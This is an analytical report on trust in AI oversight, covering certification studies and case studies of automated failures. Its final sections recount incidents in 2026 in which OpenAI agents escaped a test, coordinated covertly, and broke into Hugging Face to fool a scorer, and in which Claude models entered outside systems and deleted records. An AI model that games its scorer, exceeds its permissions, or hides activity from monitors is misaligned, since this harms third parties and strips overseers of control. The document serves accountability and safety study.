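Participants' trust then changed substantially when they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. This reaction is understandable, but one result is a poor way to judge an adviser, since a good one can lose money in a bad year. The proof covered only whether the AI respected clients' preferences, so a loss didn't contradict it. People gave more weight to one noisy result than to a guarantee about every possible client, perhaps because they understood the result.

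People can judge an AI system better from experience when they see many of its results. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an academic study, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in reliability, and only some were certified. Before using them, participants with a certified system trusted it about 11% more than the others trusted theirs, and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, reliability had the strongest influence on trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.

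The certificate did have some lasting effects. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. The certificate also made users of unreliable systems more likely to follow correct advice, which suggests that it kept some of them from rejecting a flawed but useful tool.

This comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, and participants did fairly well, because their trust came to depend on how good the system was. But they could see its mistakes within a single session. Without such feedback, users could keep a mistaken first impression for years.

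Like the discerning users in Alalawi and colleagues' model, people in these experiments cared who backed a certificate, but showed little sign of noticing how rigorous the check was. None of these studies put the same label from the same auditor on a careful check and a sloppy one and gave participants realistic clues to the difference. Such an experiment would show more directly whether the public can keep certifiers honest.

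### The case for certifying results

Supporters of certification can reply that weak labels should be replaced with better ones. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) for independent certificates based on what AI systems do in use. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars lose out. An AI company that spends heavily on safety has the same problem when a competitor can copy its marketing for almost nothing.

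Like consumers, investors seem to have this problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem. A company that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, rivals and people who want to sue it, so companies have a reason to keep quiet. Unverified disclosures also earn little trust. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider audits of a company's internal procedures insufficient too. They want certifiers to measure a system's effects on the people who use it or are subject to its decisions, and to keep measuring after its release, because a model can do well in tests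 and still cause harm in a particular workplace. They think a certificate for high-stakes uses should also require evidence that the system does some good.

A label that depended on continuing results would answer much of the objection, because a system that got worse after an update would lose the label. In the example of the two auditors, measuring results should lower *u*, because fewer unsound systems would pass.

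It would work less well for rare disasters, since certifiers can't wait for one to happen before refusing a certificate. For these dangers they would still have to inspect safeguards, procedures and test results, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider insufficient evidence on their own.

If buyers can't distinguish a demanding certificate from an easy one, certificates themselves become a market for lemons, in which companies choose the cheapest label that customers accept and the demanding certifier loses business. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees foresaw part of this when they worried about too many labels with different standards. Certification would then need public oversight of its own. A public body could limit the damage by licensing certifiers, rechecking a sample of their decisions and publishing how many bad systems each had passed.

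De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. This distrust is sensible if nearly every company has applied for certification and only bad systems have failed. But it is unfair to a small company that has a sound system and couldn't afford the audit, and it pressures every company to get some label, whether or not the label means much.

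### How one failure affects trust in other systems

News of a failure can lower confidence in systems that had nothing to do with it. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung describe 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read that a state had miscalculated benefits, with half told that an algorithm was responsible and half that a person was. They then rated how likely another state's algorithm or employee was to make similar mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

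In a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, the average was 4.81 for another algorithm and 4.30 for another person. The gap was similar among technology workers and among people who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain it.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as an outside group whose members are much alike, whereas they know from experience how much humans differ. When they asked directly, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people doing the same work (4.46). Participants answered this after predicting further errors, however, and may have been justifying the prediction they had just made. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the description of the systems:

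| What participants read | Expected error by another algorithm | Expected error by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, nothing about similarity | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, told that systems or staff differ between states | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | – |

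Telling people that the states' algorithms had little in common removed most of the gap, and the remainder wasn't statistically significant. Putting a person in charge of the final decision also removed the gap. Participants who were more uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

None of these comparisons included a group that had read about no failure. Some participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes from the start, in which case the gap overstates how much the news changed their minds. The result for differing systems is some evidence against this, since a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the extra information. But participants read an unusually blunt statement that the algorithms shared "very few similarities", which was almost an instruction to disregard the first failure.

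Generalising from one AI failure to other systems is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies buy from different contractors or build their own systems, so one agency's failure may reveal little about another's system. But if two agencies use the same supplier's model, a fault in one system is a good reason to worry about the other. These experiments predate ChatGPT, and many organisations now build their services on models from a handful of companies, so today's public may be right to generalise more often than the participants were.

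The loss of confidence can keep people from services they need. One study compared parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes with parents who had read about a person's mistakes. The first group was less willing to apply for family benefits from a state that used an algorithm than the second group was to apply to a state that used a person. In another study, trust in a police department that used an algorithm to prevent child abuse averaged 2.52 out of 7 after a different department's algorithm had failed, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on a person.

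Human oversight reassured people in these experiments, but they knew only that a person would make the final decision, not whether that person would have the time, knowledge or authority to overrule the algorithm. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day could be as reassuring as one who examines each case, so a promise of human review, like a label, could reassure people even when the review is cursory.

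### Efficiency and the sense of control

Confidence can also fall before anything has gone wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave about 1,200 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that nobody could see how the AI reached its decisions, or that people might be unable to challenge those decisions.

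Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised people's sense of losing control over government decisions by 0.36 points, from 4.14. Adding any of the three risks raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level when humans did the work. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

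The rise in trust may be partly due to the wording of the questions. One of the two statements used to measure trust said that the government can be relied on "to make quick and good decisions", and people who have just read about faster services are likely to agree with it more. The human version didn't describe a comparable improvement, so the experiment can't separate a liking for AI from a liking for efficiency. Efficiency doesn't explain the growing sense of lost control, since it would hardly make people feel more at the mercy of anonymous forces.

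Wuttke and colleagues recommend that governments discuss the risks as well as the efficiency of these systems, warning that early gains may give way to distrust as people learn how the systems work. If claimants can't challenge a decision, lower trust is the right response to being told so, and silence would only preserve trust that the government hasn't earned. Governments would do better to give claimants a right of appeal. The experiment suggests that people care about having one, but it only described the lack of an appeal, so it doesn't show how much trust a working appeal process would restore.

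### What one operator's failure costs the others

Longoni and colleagues' findings give regulators a reason to set common standards, because an operator that neglects safety puts other operators' reputations at risk as well as its own. In an invented example, ten agencies use AI, and a serious failure at one costs that agency €10 million in lost public confidence, through extra complaints and people avoiding its services, and costs each of the other nine €3 million. The total is €37 million. A safety measure that lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points is then worth €1 million to the agency that pays for it, but €3.7 million to all ten together. If the measure costs €2 million, the agency will turn it down unless someone makes it pay or shares the cost. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people whose benefits were wrong, which would usually be the better reason to act.

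Shared reputations can also tempt operators to protect one another. If every agency suffers when one failure becomes public, all ten have an interest in keeping it quiet, and so does a regulator whose job includes promoting AI. Secrecy would keep confidence high but leave the same fault in place at other agencies.

A regulator can limit unjustified damage to trust more honestly by quickly finding out what failed and which other systems share the fault. The experiments suggest that telling people other agencies' systems are different would reassure them, but this is fair only when it is true. To know whether it is, the regulator needs a record of which agencies use which suppliers and models, and investigators who can trace a fault from one system to another.

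## Failures in public services, transport and war

Investigators sometimes find that people had known for years about the fault that caused a failure. This happened with Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid.

### Robodebt

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. A computer divided a person's yearly earnings, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't explain it received a demand for repayment.

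Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have. The scheme covered earnings as far back as 2010–11, so she might have to find payslips several years old to show that she had reported her income correctly.

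The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The judge added that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts.

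In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which was based on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that how income was assessed would not change. The committee approved it. These details come from the 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. The Federal Court of Australia quoted the report at length.

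The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues from the other department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The report cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct, although the Royal Commission had found that Morrison did not ask why the legal advice seemed to have changed and so allowed cabinet to be misled.

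The sixth person, another senior official, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman began examining Robodebt in early 2017, when the scheme had already attracted heavy public criticism. According to the Royal Commission, the Department of Social Services sent the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice along with newer, incorrect advice, and claimed that the scheme had changed since the earlier advice. It withheld its 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for another two and a half years.

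This was worse than having no investigation, because ministers could now answer critics by citing an independent report. The Ombudsman was not necessarily careless, since even a diligent auditor can approve an unsound system if the organisation being audited chooses which documents the auditor sees.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Bill Shorten, a later minister, cited the Royal Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging, roughly one for every 1,000 people who received a debt. Each ruling left the method in place for everyone else. The department could have appealed, but that would have made the rulings public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the department accepted individual defeats and went on averaging. The government abandoned the practice only after the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser,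 advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid.

Even then, outsiders could not tell how much officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved a A$112 million settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$475 million in additional compensation. The claims now included deliberate or reckless abuse of public office.

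The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and it asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. Publication alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because by the end of 2016 critics already understood the averaging and were questioning whether it was lawful. But they did not have the government's legal advice or the tribunal's rulings.

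Two of the Royal Commission's less technical recommendations could have stopped the scheme. The first, attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to a proposal before it reaches cabinet, could have done so in 2015. The second, publishing important tribunal rulings, could have done so in 2017. The Commission also proposed a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since carried out the recommendations on cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman. Agencies have been slower to disclose their use of automation. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that in October 2025 only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions disclosed that they were using it.

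### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt applied one crude rule to everyone, whereas the Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated system that discriminated among parents in deciding whom to suspect of claiming too much childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. It also gave people on low incomes higher risk scores, as NL Times reports, and it learned to do this without anyone having to write a rule that poor parents were suspicious.

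A model trained on past cases can also reproduce officials' past suspicions. Suppose dual nationals make no more errors than anyone else, but officials have checked them four times as often. If the training data counts unchecked applications as correct, dual nationals will seem to make four times as many errors. The model will then flag dual nationals for checks more often, and the extra errors officials find will appear to confirm its scores.

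Officials penalised tens of thousands of families on suspicion alone, according to a press article archived in the AI Incident Database. Many of the families had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities, and the resulting debts pushed them into poverty. Some victims killed themselves. The authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care, though some of them might have gone into care anyway.

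The scandal came to light partly because some people could see many families' cases at once. A parent who had lost her benefit could see only her own letter, which might have looked like an ordinary mistake. But a daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records about parents with dual nationality. Both went to the Dutch data protection authority, and the news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw made its investigation public (DutchNews.nl, 2019).

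The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority says that its model stopped using nationality in October 2018 and that it had deleted the last of the data by mid-2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

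In late 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. Early that year the regulator had said it lacked the staff to finish its investigation in time to issue a fine. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found tax staff had also been told to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud. The discrimination was therefore in the officials' rules as well as in the software.

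Taxpayers paid the fine, and the money went back into the general budget that funds the tax authority, as a lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out. This undercuts the usual assumption in models of regulation that a fine hurts whoever pays it. The cabinet's resignation was a heavier penalty, but it came more than two years after the tax authority's model had stopped using nationality.

Enforcing the 2014 deletion would have removed the most obvious form of discrimination, but it might not have removed all of it because, as Amnesty International notes, a postcode can stand in for nationality. A better safeguard would have been for an outside auditor to compare how often families from different backgrounds lost their benefit, which is roughly what the daycare centre did by accident. The auditor would have needed to know people's nationality, which the tax authority was supposed to delete. A regulator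 could collect this information for a sample of families and keep it from the officials who decide claims.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her. Cruise later acknowledged that the taxi's software then mistook the collision for a side impact, and that the car pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She was seriously injured.

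California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, met Cruise the next morning. According to Smart Cities Dive, the DMV says that Cruise didn't mention the dragging at that meeting and at first withheld the footage of it. On 24 October, the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

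Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. After three months the firm concluded that nobody had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed technical difficulties, poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about those at General Motors.

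Public authorities later took a harsher view. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The federal road safety regulator had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and California's utilities commission had imposed one of $112,500. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million.

The other consequences did the company far more harm. Cruise lost its permit, dismissed many of its leaders and cut about a quarter of its workforce, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. Hiding the dragging probably did the company more damage than the crash did. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash. But the DMV also objected to what the car did, and it might have suspended the permit for that reason even if Cruise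 had been open from the start. General Motors may also have had other reasons to give up on an expensive business.

Because Cruise stayed silent, the regulator lacked the most important fact about the accident, and other cars with the same software stayed on the road in the meantime. If a rule had required operators to hand over the full video and sensor records within hours, the regulator would not have had to rely on what Cruise's staff chose to say in a meeting. Such a rule would not have saved the pedestrian. To do that, Cruise would have had to test beforehand whether its cars could tell when someone was trapped underneath.

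Even so, the DMV acted much faster than anyone did over Robodebt, suspending the permit 22 days after the accident. The department had a specific event to investigate, video of it and a permit it could suspend by itself, while the Ombudsman had none of these.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN fact-finding mission reported more than 150 deaths in total, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168.

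The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. It had since acquired its own walls, entrances and playground, and satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade. An American intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. That database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

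At the next stage, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system, to combine intelligence from many sources and help choose and rank targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do work in minutes that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some staff relied on it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection teams, and none of their members reviewed the site.

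Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software failed, Hindustan Times reports. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, staff trusted Maven to keep a commitment that Palantir says it never made. Both sides could be describing the same mistake, since the software may have done what Palantir promised while nobody checked the data because everyone assumed someone else was doing so. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though not that it would have caught this error in time.

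The speed of the campaign made the gap more dangerous. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if a target database were 99.9% accurate and its errors were independent, 1,000 strikes would have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one wrong target (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>).

None of this shows that AI chose to attack a school. The head of US Central Command said that people made the final decisions, and former officials cited by Livingstone blamed people rather than AI. But if staff had too little time to question what the system showed them, their final decision added little protection. The safeguards most likely to have prevented the strike were ordinary ones: a link between the two databases, a rule against using old imagery without a new check, or one member of a civilian-protection team who had time to notice a playground.

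This account is less certain than those of the other three cases. The US government at first blamed Iran, and by late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its investigation. Most of the details come from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, so the many newspaper reports are largely not independent of one another. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its findings are not binding, and it could not compel the Pentagon to hand over its files in the way the Royal Commission could compel Australian departments.

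### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures to look for patterns that single cases don't show. The AI Incident Database accepts incident reports from the public and archives news coverage of each incident. An OECD monitor uses software to find and group news articles about harm from AI. Stanford HAI's 2025 index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

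Such a rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. The number of incidents in a database built from news is

uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that reach the database

and the database shows only the result. In this invented example, the count rises although each use has become safer:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failures per 10,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
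| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share that reaches the database | 30% | 40% |
| Incidents in the database | 30 | 80 |

To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how often people used AI and how many failures went unreported. Operators can measure use, as robotaxi companies do when they record miles driven. Unreported failures are much harder to count because journalists write about what is new, dramatic or close to home. They were certain to cover a robotaxi dragging a woman in San Francisco, but they may miss a welfare office that wrongly refuses 2,000 claims in a country with few reporters.

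The counts also give very different events equal weight. The Cruise collision injured one person and the Dutch scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, but each may be a single entry. Robodebt relied on a simple average, which may not count as AI, but a database that excluded it would miss one of the largest automated failures on record. These collections are more useful for finding faults that have already happened elsewhere. An agency planning a fraud model can look up the Dutch case and check whether its own model uses nationality or a proxy for it.

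### Failures that leave no record

In all four cases, someone had information that could have prevented or shortened the harm, but it didn't reach a person who would act on it. Investigators chose these cases because the warnings had failed, so they don't show how often warnings inside large organisations go unheeded. For example, if government lawyers objected to 20 unlawful schemes and ministers dropped 19 of them, the public would hear only about the one that went ahead and became a scandal, even though legal advice had stopped 95% of the schemes.

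Known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because a cover-up that succeeds completely leads to no inquiry and no database entry. Concealment may therefore be more common than these cases suggest. Robodebt looked like mere incompetence to a judge in 2021, before the documents came out. Failures by private companies may be especially easy to miss, since a company can settle with its victims on condition that they stay silent.

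Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The analyst's note from 2019 is now the most important fact about the school in Minab, but at the time it was one of a great many observations, some of which were presumably wrong or trivial. An investigator who says officials should have acted on a warning also needs to ask how many similar warnings they received and what acting on all of them would have required.

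The four cases are also a poor guide to newer dangers. None of them involved a criminal misusing AI or a system acting outside its operators' control, as OpenAI's models did when they left their test environment in July 2026. The cases are good evidence of how a particular safeguard can fail, but not of how often it works. Regulators could fill part of that gap by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. A near miss might be a debt scheme that lawyers stopped or a school that a reviewer removed from a target list. Organisations would have to trust that an honest report wouldn't automatically lead to a penalty, and they already know from the Cruise case that a dishonest one can be penalised.

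## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. Other companies and regulators could learn from a failure that did limited harm, provided they could find out what had happened. California said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, and as Platformer points out, OpenAI had no duty to publish the detailed account it eventually gave. Outsiders therefore know mostly what the two companies chose to publish and what OpenAI let investigators see.

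OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards in the models' public versions. The models ran as agents, with each copy of a model pursuing a task through a long series of actions on a computer. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

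### The sequence of events

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | August |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and trace it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call responders advise that the test need not stop | August |
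| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They make repairs and resume testing on 7 July | August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | 16 July, with the culprit unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | August |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems | August |
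| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 21 July |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack on it, not yet knowing that OpenAI's own models had carried it out. OpenAI found the connection three days later, when its staff came across stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded private data, including a file from a user's account. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the models, datasets and apps it hosts for the public, and said its published software was clean. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. In its first public statement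 and its updates, OpenAI (2026) also said the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read material.

### Warnings that stayed inside the company

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in. It says the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had noticed such activity in May. Warnings had stalled in much the same way before the Minab strike.

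The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have". OpenAI also admits in the summary that its main tool for catching misbehaviour, software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, wasn't running on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of the tool would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

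That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its detection of this kind of behaviour. Staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and testing continued. Another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the failure better than more monitoring alone, though it is still a company rule. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

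*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". Nobody outside the company could have reacted to these early warnings, so a customer or official who trusted OpenAI in June to contain its models had no chance to lose that trust when containment failed.

### What OpenAI volunteered

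OpenAI deserves some credit for naming itself publicly within a day or so of making the connection. But it might not have been able to stay silent for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI did not say that its discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, or mention the warnings from May, June and early July.

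More details came out over the next five weeks, under some pressure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the details for others to study. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points long, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account and noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

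Releasing information slowly can be justified, because early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but the outside investigators concluded that this wasn't the main reason.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave and what they can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

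METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had quickly worked out how to produce the test's answers, but they believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, in which case the attack did not help them.

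These findings answer some of the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on in advance. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's response. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

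OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

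There was also too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

METR depended on OpenAI for documents much as the Australian Ombudsman depended on the department behind Robodebt. The main differences are that METR published the limits of its access, and that OpenAI supplied fuller data when METR said the first sets were incomplete. Even so, METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it, so the evidence for the main claims varies a good deal:

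| Claim | Evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July | Hugging Face's own records, and transcripts that METR read |
| Hundreds of agents cooperated, mainly to fool the scorer | METR's analysis of data that OpenAI supplied |
| Public models on Hugging Face were intact | Hugging Face's own checks |
| Staff misjudged alerts on 27 June and 5 July | None in METR's report |
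| OpenAI's customers were unaffected | None in METR's report |
| OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the agents | None in METR's report |

OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI and its lawyers. The admission about the alerts is easy to believe because it embarrasses the company. The last two claims make the company look good, so they need outside confirmation more.

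### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic, a competitor, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar failures. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that the company found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations. A setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no connection.

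Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incident dated from April. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, using AI to sort its security alerts. Smaller organisations may lack such defences, so regulators can't rely on victims to discover these failures.

Anthropic's disclosure was therefore more voluntary than OpenAI's, since at least two of the victims had no idea that there was anything to disclose. But its first account was also too kind to its models. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and listed ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. In a later assessment, Anthropic revised much of this:

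| Subject | Account of 30 July | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four, the earliest in January |
| Why the models attacked | They believed the targets were simulated | Their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite strong contrary evidence |
| Worst breach of data | Access to several hundred rows in a database | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
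| The model that stopped when it realised its target was real | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran the test |

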